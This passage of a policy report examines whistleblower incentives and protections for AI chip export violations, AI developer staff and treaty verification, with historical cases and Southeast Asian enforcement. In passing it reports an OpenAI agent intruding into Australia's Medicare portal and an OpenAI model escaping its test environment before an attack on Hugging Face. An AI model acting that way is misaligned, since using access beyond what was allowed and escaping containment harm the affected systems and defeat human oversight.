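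The export programme would start at a disadvantage to the SEC's, because banks and listed companies mostly have American assets that the SEC can reach, whereas a chip reseller in Singapore may have little more than a bank account and an office. Some chip violators do have substantial assets, including server makers with headquarters in California, and the programme should produce larger awards in those cases than in cases against the middlemen who often do the smuggling.

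### Weak tips and too few investigators

The prospect of several million dollars may encourage employees to exaggerate. The Senate version discourages this by requiring sworn information for an award, and both versions let the department bar people who repeatedly submit reports that aren't credible. A company and an employee who staged a violation to claim the reward would lose money, because a $10 million fine would bring an award of at most $3 million. An employee could in theory trick an employer into breaking the law, but Grunewald found no example of this in other successful programmes.

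Honest but weak reports may be the bigger burden. In June 2025 a single BIS officer handled investigations and inspections across South-East Asia and Australasia. If 200 reports arrived from that region in a year and each took two days to assess, one person would need nearly two years to assess them all. IAPS replies that insiders' reports would be better than BIS's existing leads because they come with documents and context. It adds that BIS received a 23% budget increase for 2026 and plans to hire more agents.

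The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) originally gave the department 180 days to finish an investigation unless the case was particularly complex. The Senate removed that deadline before passing the bill, which now requires only urgency and a "reasonable amount of time". Officials could open an investigation to satisfy the 60-day rule and then leave it unfinished for years.

### Going straight to the government

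According to IAPS, three-quarters of the SEC's whistleblowers in the 2021 financial year first tried an internal channel. This should mostly reassure companies that fear employees will go to the government without giving the company a chance to fix a problem. The SEC also encourages employees to report internally first by rewarding those who do, even if the company then turns itself in.

The Senate's chip bill gives most employees no incentive to report internally first. It requires the department to consider a report's timeliness when setting the award, which may encourage employees to go to the government first. That order would often be sensible when managers are part of the scheme, but when a seller has made an honest mistake, an internal report could stop the shipment the same day.

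### Informants abroad

Allowing foreigners to claim awards is probably one of the bill's most useful features, because much of the diversion happens outside the United States. The SEC has received reports from more than 130 countries. IAPS notes that the anonymous tip-off in the Singapore server case suggests that foreign insiders may come forward even without this programme.

American courts can't easily protect them, however. The bill lets a dismissed whistleblower sue in a US district court, but a judge may decide that the law doesn't apply to a Malaysian working for a Malaysian company. In 2014 an appeals court in New York rejected a similar claim by a Taiwanese man who had worked for Siemens in China, because Congress had not clearly extended the securities law's protection abroad. Even a favourable judgment would be hard to enforce against a company with no American assets. The technician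 in Malaysia would therefore have to rely mainly on anonymity, which could be hard to keep because perhaps only ten people in the data centre knew about the customer.

### Laws for the staff of AI developers

An employee who reported that an AI company had skipped a safety test wouldn't qualify for any of these rewards, because skipping a test doesn't break export law. Employees at AI developers rely on other laws, which protect them but don't give them a share of the fine.

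California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain safety employees for reporting a serious danger. These employees may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the matter. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) criticise the law's high threshold in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The danger must arise from a "catastrophic" risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It is doubtful whether the OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal would qualify.

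But SB 53 also protects these employees when they report a violation of the law itself, which makes it more useful than the threshold suggests. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, so an employee can report a company for breaking its own rules. If a company writes a voluntary commitment it made in Seoul into its framework, that commitment can become enforceable in California. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report.

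A draft federal AI bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of one of its sponsors, quoted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The draft includes its own whistleblower protections.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. They can report through an internal channel or directly to an authority, and the AI Office has accepted anonymous reports through a secure online tool since November 2025. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it. However, it works through the national laws of EU members. An engineer in San Francisco can send the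 AI Office a report, but those laws are unlikely to stop an employer in California from dismissing her.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give AI workers their first dedicated federal protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical provisions for the defence bill in June 2026. Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and Grassley's may have been one of them.

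| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | Money | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who handle serious safety risks at frontier developers | Breaches of SB 53; specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks | No reward | In force |
| EU directive with the AI Act | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | No reward; compensation under national law | In force |
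| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | No reward; double back pay | Not passed |

Proving retaliation can be difficult under any of these laws. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 and the European directive help by shifting part of the burden of proof to the employer, which must show that it had a legitimate reason once the employee has made an initial case. The Senate's chip bill contains no such rule.

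### Dangerous but legal

American whistleblower laws for private employees mostly protect reports of particular kinds of illegal conduct, but an AI system can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing law would protect an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model would escape from its test environment, as happened before the attack on Hugging Face, and warned a government body. New York's employment law is an exception among the states because it can protect warnings about public danger even when no law has been broken.

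Grassley's bill would narrow this gap by protecting reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Federal employees have had protection under this standard for decades, and courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe before reporting a danger. The employee in the example would have a good case if she could describe the weakness in the test environment, but a poor one if she merely thought that the company was developing AI too quickly.

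These laws less clearly protect employees who report a broken promise. Suppose a signatory of the White House Accord never hires the external auditor it promised. That breaks no statute and may not create a specific danger that an employee can identify. The employee would have better protection for reporting that the company had lied to customers or investors about an audit, because that lie could be illegal.

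### Confidentiality agreements

AI companies need to protect trade secrets, and most of their staff sign agreements not to reveal them. Some departing employees have also had to choose between their shares and their freedom to criticise the company. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. That is about the same as the minimum award for reporting a violation that leads to a $20 million fine, but OpenAI tied the shares to his silence. It backed down after press coverage.

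That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, describes such agreements having the same effect on people who want to inform Congress or the government.

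An agreement that an employee has signed can deter a report even if no court would enforce it, because few employees can afford to test it in court. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent the reports it protects, and the European directive doesn't allow employees to sign away their rights. The House's chip amendment forbids employers to impede reports to the Commerce Department. The amendment would not have helped Kokotajlo, whose concerns were not about exports and who wanted to be free to speak publicly.

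Employees who warn the public usually have less protection than those who report to an authority. The European directive protects public warnings mainly when the authorities have failed to act in time, normally within three months, or when the public is in imminent danger. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI threatened human existence. Such a general warning would probably not be specific enough to be protected under Grassley's bill.

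## Would insiders reveal a violation ordered by their own government?

An engineer whose company breaks the law can report it to a regulator or a court. If her own government ordered a training run that an international agreement forbids, the regulators and courts work for the violator, and telling a foreign inspector may count as treason. California's and Europe's whistleblower laws are designed for situations where the government wants to hear about the violation.

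Researchers who design AI treaties want the treaty itself to protect whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues base three of their six layers of verification on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. All three rely on secrets being hard to keep in a large group, and they need almost no new technology. Scher and Thiergart rate it as highly feasible for states to set up whistleblower programmes and interviews in under a year, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear.

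### How many people would have to keep quiet?

If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 87% when 200 people know and 18% when 20 do, by the formula used earlier for sampling training logs.

Large AI projects have usually needed far more than 20 people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many people who would know about a hidden data centre, such as builders, guards, accountants and suppliers. A state that put its data centre under water to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that have built an underwater data centre, and that company's staff could report it.

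Fewer people are indispensable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by David Luan, head of an Amazon AI laboratory, that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge amount of compute to develop a leading model. AI systems are also taking over some of the engineering. Baker and colleagues expect managers and data-centre staff to still be needed, and suggest training the AI systems that do engineering to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove that training, but doing so would involve another person who might reveal the violation.

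A short violation also leaves less time for someone to come forward. If each person has the same 1% yearly chance of doing so, the chance that at least one comes forward during a 90-day training run is 39% for 200 people and 5% for 20. Insiders are therefore more likely to expose a hidden data centre that operates for years than a single run at a declared one.

### Why the real chance may be much lower

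The calculation assumes that everyone decides separately, and a government can do a lot to prevent that.

Secrecy reduces the number of people who know about a violation. An engineer may know that her chips are training a large model but not what her government has told inspectors about it. Of 200 people working on a training run, perhaps only 20 know that it is forbidden, and security officers can choose those 20 for their loyalty. If that lowers each person's yearly chance of reporting from 1% to 0.1%, the chance that anyone reports the violation in a given year falls to about 2%.

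Shared beliefs matter most in large groups. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole staff considers the violation a patriotic duty, so nobody reports it. Otherwise they have doubts, and each has a 2% yearly chance of reporting. Each person's average chance is then 1%. If 200 people each had an independent 1% chance, there would be an 87% chance of at least one report in a year. With the shared belief, the chance is 49%, and it would stay below 50% even with 2,000 people.

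One arrest can frighten everyone who hears about it into silence. Insiders may also wait for a colleague to take the risk of reporting a violation first.

Shared beliefs could also help the inspectors. Scher and colleagues argue that people working on a secret project to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) may fear it themselves. If a test went badly wrong, dozens of them might become willing to talk in the same week.

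### Dimona and Biopreparat

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear research centre near Dimona from 1977 to 1985. In 1986 he told the Sunday Times in London what he knew and gave it photographs he had secretly taken at the centre. Experts used his figures to estimate that Israel had enough plutonium for about 150 nuclear weapons. According to published accounts, the centre employed about 2,700 people, of whom perhaps 150 could enter the underground plant where he worked. American officials had long had suspicions about Dimona, but no insider is known to have gone public before Vanunu, although the reactor had been running for over twenty years.

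Israeli agents lured Vanunu from Britain to Italy, drugged him and took him to Israel, where a court convicted him in a closed trial. He spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. As of 2026, Israel still doesn't let him leave the country. Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the secret he exposed was not a treaty violation.

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. In 1974 it had created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed germs for use in war and employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. In 1979 an anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people and made Western governments suspicious, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

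The Soviet Union kept the true size of Biopreparat, its biological weapons programme, secret for 15 years. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior biologist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed that it was ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Ken Alibek, its second-ranking scientist, confirmed this after defecting to the United States in 1992. Neither man was imprisoned, as Vanunu was. Pasechnik lived for another 12 years after defecting, and Alibek made a new career in America.

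Both cases suggest that far fewer than 1% of insiders disclose a violation each year. One disclosure by 150 people in 20 years is a rate of about 0.03% a year. Nobody knows how many Biopreparat employees understood the real purpose of their work, but if only one in a hundred did, one defector in 15 years is a rate of about 0.02%.

| People who know | Chance of a report within a year at 1% each | At 0.1% each | At 0.03% each |
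|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% | 6% |
| 1,254 (as many as Google named for Gemini) | Over 99% | 71% | 31% |

These historical rates are very rough. Other insiders may have talked to foreign intelligence agencies without the public ever learning of it, in which case the true rate is higher. Some programmes may have stayed secret altogether and so be missing from the sample, which would make the true rate lower. Vanunu and Pasechnik also had no treaty to protect them, so a good whistleblower programme might do better. If it tripled the rate from 0.03% to about 0.1%, a hidden data centre known to 200 people would have an 18% chance of exposure in its first year and a 63% chance within five. That might be enough to deter a cautious government.

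Pasechnik took his information to Britain rather than to an international body, so other members of the convention depended on what the British chose to share. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each wants to catch the other. This would work less well if the two agreed to keep quiet about each other's violations.

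### Rotblat's citizen reporting

In *Societal Verification* (1993), Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the American atomic bomb project in 1944 for reasons of conscience, addressed the fear that a world without nuclear weapons would be impossible to police. Inspectors and satellites could miss a few hidden bombs, so he wanted treaties and national laws to make it every citizen's duty to report a violation to an international authority.

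The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a draft treaty that the United Nations circulated, includes the idea in separate provisions on the responsibility to report violations and on protection for people who provide information. According to TRANSCEND's *Protecting Whistleblowers*, this protection includes a right to asylum. No state has put the draft into force, so nobody has been able to observe how many citizens would report violations, how long a violation would stay secret, or what would happen to those who reported it.

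Rotblat's case is not encouraging. He disapproved of the bomb project enough to leave it, but he didn't reveal its existence to the public, and it stayed officially secret until the United States bombed Hiroshima. A legal duty to report might persuade more people to speak, because they could say they were obeying their country's law. With AI, though, most citizens would have nothing to report. People living near a data centre can see trucks and cooling towers, but they can't tell whether a training run inside has passed 10^26 FLOP.

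### A channel the government can't watch

Vanunu's improvised channel to the press failed him. According to one account, a journalist who was helping him sell his story also offered it to the Israeli consulate. Two men who said they were security officers questioned his brother three days before Vanunu flew to London.

Software such as Tor, which hides who is communicating over the internet, can't protect someone whose computer the government has tampered with or whose desk is under a camera. Scher and Thiergart therefore want reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. Baker and colleagues propose a building near the workplace that the inspectors guard themselves. It would work roughly as follows:

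1. The treaty requires the state to send relevant employees there regularly, so a visit doesn't make anyone look suspicious.
2. Every visit lasts the same time, whether or not the employee has something to report.
3. The employee reads the parts of her employer's declaration that concern her work. Representatives of both sides supervise the computer, but neither can see the screen.
4. She tells the inspectors in private whether the declaration matches what she knows.

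Letting employees read the declaration could make a violation much harder to hide. An engineer who has never heard of a violation may still notice that the declaration lists a run on her chips during two weeks when she was working on another model. She can tell the inspectors this without handing over any code. Baker and colleagues propose limiting what employees may disclose and having both sides agree on the questions in advance. If an inspector pressed her for trade secrets, she could complain to her employer.

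If 200 employees each spent half an hour in the building every quarter, the visits would take 100 hours. That is manageable, but TSMC has around 100,000 employees, so inspectors would have to select the most relevant ones. A cheating state might leave the best-informed people off the list or send impostors, though each impostor would be another person who could reveal the deception. Inspectors could compare the list with publications and social media, and test whether people have the knowledge their jobs require.

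Wasil and colleagues recognise that a state suspected of a violation might block its employees from contacting inspectors. They propose regular in-person interviews, which need the state's permission. The state could stop sending people, but the inspectors would notice immediately.

A report can also endanger the informant later. If inspectors arrive the following week at a secret site that only 20 people knew about, the government has a short list of suspects. The inspectors could hide the reason for their visit by going to several innocent sites first, but this would give the violator more time.

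The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a more basic problem. Its Article X lets informants report confidentially to a central technical body, which may accept anonymous reports, and makes it a violation to disclose an informant's identity without authorisation. But it also requires the body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. A Chinese engineer's report about a secret Chinese training run could therefore reach the Chinese government, and the details might identify her even without her name. The treaty would need to exempt informants' reports from this rule. Until then, she would be safer reporting directly to the United States, which Article X also allows.

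### Interviews with staff

Some people who would never volunteer information may reveal it under questioning. For example, inspectors could interview twenty engineers separately about when the chips were out of service for repairs, then compare their answers and check them against power readings. Twenty people would find it hard to agree on every detail of a false story, but a government has plenty of time to rehearse them. Baker and colleagues say the method's success depends on how well the accomplices can lie.

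Whether a researcher reveals a violation also depends on who else is present at the interview. Scher and Thiergart want interviews to take place in neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety. Article IX of the draft treaty would instead allow the researcher's home state to oversee the interview and prevent misconduct. This could protect her from an inspector who tried to bully or recruit her, but she is unlikely to admit to a secret programme in front of her own government.

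In January 2003, Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector in Iraq, reported that all eleven people his team had asked to interview privately had insisted on Iraqi supervision. Since Iraq had no stockpiles to hide, these refusals were poor evidence of guilt. A better compromise might be to let an official watch interviews through a window without hearing them.

A reliable lie detector would make interviews far more useful. None exists, and Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing one, because it could be abused. A government could, for example, use it when asking each of its 200 engineers whether they had talked to the inspectors, so the detector would expose whistleblowers at least as effectively as violations.

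### Asylum

Article X forbids states to punish informants in any way, from dismissal to imprisonment, and extends this protection to family members and close associates. It also cancels any confidentiality agreement that would prevent a report. States must offer asylum to informants and their families, give them safe-conduct papers and arrange secure travel.

There is some precedent for offering whistleblowers refuge abroad. Since 1949, US law has allowed the government to admit up to a hundred defectors a year, plus their immediate families, for reasons of national security or intelligence. A 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no comparable protection. They think the 1951 Refugee Convention could provide a framework, but states may have to amend it to clarify that it covers people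 persecuted for reporting on AI.

The hardest part for an informant is getting out of the country. Pasechnik and Alibek had to reach the West before anyone could protect them, and Vanunu was already in Britain when Israeli agents went after him. A government that is secretly breaking the treaty can't be trusted to honour safe-conduct papers. An informant who asked for asylum inside the inspectors' guarded building would give up her anonymity and would still have to get from there to an airport.

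The ban on retaliation may be more useful than it looks. Under Article X, imprisoning an informant would itself violate the treaty, and a well-known researcher's arrest is much harder to hide than a training run. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of noticing an arrest, because Article IX lets them monitor where people with experience of restricted research work. The threat of a further penalty won't deter a government that already expects to be caught, but it could protect informants in a country that wants to stay in the treaty.

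### Paying people to report their own country

American programmes pay informants a share of the fine, but a government that breaks a treaty may never pay one. Other states would have to provide the money, which would look a lot like paying spies. Scher and colleagues warn that payments could be seen as rewarding citizens for turning against their own countries. Article X doesn't provide for any payments.

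Baker and colleagues list financial rewards among the possible incentives for whistleblowers. They expect states to regard a formal whistleblower programme as more legitimate than espionage. This seems right if a government has agreed to the payments in advance, because the informant is then holding it to its own promise. But the rule would have to apply to both sides. Congress would need to accept that China could pay an American engineer for reporting a secret Pentagon project, which is hard to imagine.

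Money can also make an informant easier to discredit. The journalist who helped Vanunu told him his story might be worth up to $1 million, and Israel still calls Vanunu a traitor. A pension to replace a lost career would be easier to defend than a bounty, and it might matter more to an informant who can never go home.

### False and planted reports

Rewards and asylum give people a reason to invent violations. In 1999 an Iraqi engineer, later code-named Curveball, sought asylum in Germany and described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States used his claims to argue for the 2003 invasion, and he later admitted he had made them up.

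Baker and colleagues propose paying whistleblowers only when inspectors can independently confirm an allegation. This would discourage people who lie for money, but not those who lie on a government's orders. A state could plant a false report to get inspectors into a rival's military site. A cheating state could also send inspectors so many false leads that they stopped taking real ones seriously. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so 20 convincing false reports could use up a country's allowance.

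The Sunday Times dealt with a similar risk in Vanunu's case by asking two nuclear weapons experts to examine his account and sending a reporter to Israel to confirm who he was and where he had worked. An AI engineer usually couldn't bring comparable evidence, because Baker and colleagues would not protect the transfer of models, data or code outside a confidential system. But she could name a building, the dates of a training run and the people in charge. Inspectors could compare these details with satellite images and power records before using one of their 20 inspections.

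## Why is monitoring harder for smaller states and small organisations?

Unlike the United States, most governments can't check an informant's story against their own satellite images, intercepted messages or Nvidia's sales records. They have little intelligence or technical capacity and no legal power over the foreign firms involved, and their economies often depend on those firms. They also tend to learn of violations late, if at all.

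A country can have one of these problems without the others. Singapore has a rich and capable government, but after 21 months its police still don't know where some of the servers that passed through its companies ended up.

### What Singapore can prosecute

Singapore controls exports through its Strategic Goods (Control) Act. The list of controlled goods follows four international regimes, according to Singapore Customs' *Frequently Asked Questions SGCO2025*. The American limits on AI chips are not part of any such regime, and Singapore has no legal duty to enforce them, as a trade minister told parliament in February 2025 (his full answer is in CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*).

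Prosecutors have instead relied on false statements. In the server case that began with an anonymous tip, the main charges are that buyers misled Dell, Supermicro and Asus about who would use the machines. By mid-November 2026 Singapore had charged five people and six companies. Prosecutors allege in the latest charges that two companies bought 917 servers, worth over $100 million, with good reason to think they were the proceeds of the alleged fraud (Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*). Police have seized or frozen about S$56 million in assets, most of it a single house (The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*).

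Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove that any chip reached China, or even that every server contained Nvidia chips. But the method works only if somebody lied, so a reseller who truthfully named a Malaysian buyer may have broken no Singaporean law, even if that buyer sent the servers on to Shenzhen. The charges are also untested, and one defendant and his three companies are contesting all of theirs. His lawyers told The Straits Times that the deals had to comply with several countries' rules at a time of "regulatory flux".

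Chips are also hard to monitor from Singapore. Its companies account for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but only about 1% of the chips are used there, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Multinationals often have all their purchases billed to one office and the goods shipped elsewhere. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says the government knows "exactly" how the chips inside Singapore are deployed. That may well be true, but most of the diversion risk lies in the chips that are billed to Singapore and used elsewhere.

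In November 2025, Singapore's parliament fixed one weakness in customs officers' search powers. Officers used to need reasonable proof that a building contained relevant goods before a magistrate would grant a warrant, but they sometimes learned of an offence only after the goods had left the country. Gan (2025), in *Second Reading Speech by MOS Gan Siow Huang*, told parliament that officers had failed to get warrants for this reason. The amendment lets them search for documents and computers as well as goods. This should help in future cases, but officers still can't use a Singaporean warrant to search abroad.

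Singapore has to ask others for anything beyond that. Its law minister said in March 2025 that he had requested information from the United States and Malaysia. On 24 November 2026 Wong said of the American response that "not all of it was forthcoming", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. American officials may have had a good reason to withhold information, since they were running their own criminal investigation and could have feared a leak. Singapore has also complained of "limited cooperation" from Supermicro. The company disputes this, saying that it has engaged with every request and that Megaspeed was never its customer, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*.

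### Malaysia doesn't know who imports the chips

Malaysia has far more of the hardware but far less information about it. It has approved 117 data-centre projects, some still under construction. It does not require a licence to import AI chips and has not required data centres to identify their customers. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market.

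The American threshold for renting chips to Chinese companies is about 760 H100s in a single data centre, which use roughly 1 MW. Half of Malaysia's data centre capacity is about 700 MW. Much of that probably runs ordinary cloud services, but even if only a tenth of it powered advanced AI chips, that would be about 70 times the threshold.

Malaysia's main control dates from July 2025, when the trade ministry announced that American AI chips would need a permit to leave the country. It issued the order under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* (2025) explains that section 12 is a catch-all provision covering unlisted goods if somebody knows or reasonably believes they may be used for weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*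 (2025) describes a duty on exporters to give 30 days' notice if they know or believe that the chips may go to a restricted use. This duty is narrower than the ministry's announcement suggested. A smuggler can say he thought the chips were for an online shop, and prosecutors would have to prove otherwise.

The Malaysian government's handling of Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's local subsidiary, shows how much it relies on others for evidence. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the company was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence and no foreign authority had formally asked. Three days later his ministry said it was checking with customs whether chips had been re-exported, and that its visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant did not clear the company. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that neither Singapore nor the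 United States had made a formal request. This is hard to reconcile with Singapore's account. Perhaps the police forces spoke informally, or Anwar meant only Megaspeed and not the other server case. Either way, two neighbours with a common problem seem to have gone over a year without a working exchange of records.

Johari told reporters on 18 November that he had seen no documents showing that tenants had re-exported chips, and that he would need their shipping manifests: "We cannot simply accuse" (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*). He is right to want evidence, but a smuggler is unlikely to have filed an accurate manifest, so the lack of documents showing re-exports proves very little.

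On 1 December Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and asked Washington for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. BIS should soon have much of this list from licence applications and suppliers' monthly reports, the first of which were due the same day. Sharing these records with Malaysian customs would cost almost nothing, though they wouldn't cover chips that arrived before November.

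Malaysia also plans to collect its own data by requiring data centres to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of chips they import that are under US export controls (The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026)). The government expects to put its data-centre bill to parliament in 2027. Most operators have promised their customers confidentiality, and a company that rents out only the building and the power may not know who uses the computers. An analyst quoted in the same report wants a secure channel for operators to report affected sites to the authorities without exposing commercial secrets.

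### Dependence on Washington and on Chinese customers

Both governments responded to the November licence requirement by promising to cooperate. Singapore still says it doesn't enforce American export controls, but Wong offered to help US officials carry out checks there, and Singapore and the US are discussing arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology. Malaysia went further. Its second finance minister said "We will comply" in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, and the government told data centres not to host or serve the seven firms that the US had just blacklisted, although it disputes that one of the three firms listed as Malaysian is Malaysian.

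Malaysia had little choice in how closely it monitored the Chinese customers of its data centres. Data centres and cloud projects made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was its largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore with around RM38 billion each, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Malaysia could drive away Chinese investment if it looked too closely at these customers, and could lose its supply of chips from the United States if it didn't look closely enough.

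Malaysia introduced its 2025 permit rule under the same kind of pressure. Wong, in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*, reported that the country faced a 25% American tariff at the time and had just received a letter warning about goods rerouted through third countries. An analyst told Wong that the ministry was trying to avoid becoming a target of export controls.

The November rule looks likely to do only modest damage to Malaysia's economy as a whole. In the bank CIMB's worst case, data centres lose six months of operations and a quarter of construction is postponed, which would take 0.19 percentage points off growth in 2027. Individual companies have been affected much sooner. Banking executives told The Straits Times that about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stalled, and one said that no lender would lend to a company once the United States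 began to investigate it. A Malaysian company can therefore lose financing because the United States suspects it, before any Malaysian official has seen the evidence.

This pressure gets results, but it also makes a host country a less independent source of information. Malaysia, for example, has a strong interest in telling anyone who asks that its data centres are clean.

### Australia and Canada: affected by models built elsewhere

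Australia and Canada face a different difficulty because the most capable models are built and tested mainly in the United States and China, so they cannot get access to the logs, test results or staff. Ten to fourteen weeks passed before Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare portal, and it found out only because OpenAI chose to tell it.

Both countries have set up AI safety institutes, on much smaller budgets than Britain's:

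| Institute | Funding announced | Roughly per year | Britain's budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66 million a year | £66 million | – |
| Canada (launched 2024) | C$50 million over five years | C$10 million (£5.4 million) | 12 |
| Australia (announced 2025) | A$29.9 million | A$7.5 million (£3.7 million), if spread over four years | 18 |

The Australian figure is the least certain because the multiple depends on how many years the money has to last. Over three years, the multiple would be 13.

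Besides having less money, a small institute may be refused access to models even when its staff are competent. Developers already voluntarily let Britain's institute test their models, but every additional tester takes up staff time and is another place from which secrets could leak, so they have a practical reason to prefer one large, expert institute to a dozen small ones. Canada can get some of the results through its partnership with Britain, but only those Britain decides to share.

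Canada's government is also becoming an investor in AI. In the autumn of 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that it would put $1.6 billion into Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, according to Global News. That is 32 times the five-year budget of the institute that might have to report that Cohere had broken a promise. The investment surely puts some pressure on the institute to be lenient, even if nobody ever tells it to be.

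### Resellers and small cloud firms

Small companies have to do checks that were designed for large ones. Under the November rule, even a small data centre abroad is expected to trace who owns its customers (A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026)). Singapore's customs service had already encouraged traders to vet customers, screen end users, look out for odd shipping routes and hire lawyers where necessary (Singapore Customs' *Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies* (2025)).

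Much of the cost of checking a customer is the same whatever the size of the sale. Suppose it takes $10,000 of lawyers' and researchers' time to trace a customer's owners, and chips rent for $2 an hour. A customer who rents eight chips for a year pays about $140,000, so the check costs 7% of the revenue. For a customer who rents 700 chips for a year, it costs less than 0.1%. A small firm will be tempted to skip the check or to refuse any customer with a Chinese-sounding name, and neither does much to detect diversion.

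The rental threshold gives the smallest firms some relief, because a data centre with fewer than about 760 H100s can't exceed it unless linked to others. But a local firm in Singapore or Malaysia still needs a licence to receive the chips, while an American-owned competitor in the same building may be exempt. The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge* gives the example of Singtel, Singapore's largest telecoms company, whose AI cloud has 6 MW of capacity and serves only local customers, most of them public bodies or researchers. Singtel expects little disruption and has the government's help with licences, which a start-up with twenty employees would find much harder to get.

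The exemption makes some sense for BIS, which can take an American parent company to court. But it may not match the risk well. The server makers in the American prosecutions supplied customers through intermediaries, and Supermicro is a Californian company.

### Journalists, laboratories and campaign groups

Outside organisations such as TechInsights and the New York Times have reported suspected violations before any government announced them, even though they had no right to enter buildings or demand documents.

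How much smaller states and organisations can find out depends on what other people have published or leaked. After Singapore complained about Supermicro, a Straits Times reporter visited the company's office there and found a room the size of a small classroom in a shared workspace, with one employee, who declined to comment. A police officer with a warrant could have asked for the sales records.

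Outsiders also can't finish most investigations. They can show that a company's accounts look strange or that its address is a flat, but the proof is usually in a customs database, a bank or a locked server hall. In June 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry said it was looking into press reports that a Chinese company had trained language models on Nvidia servers in the country. If a ministry in such a case says it has seen no documents, the journalists can't supply the shipping manifests.

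Governments could make these investigators more useful at little cost by publishing more detailed customs data and requiring companies to name their real owners. This would expose some honest firms' commercial secrets, and smugglers would adapt, but a prosecutor in Singapore would at least know how to use a false name in a public register to build a case.

### Is BIS too small as well?

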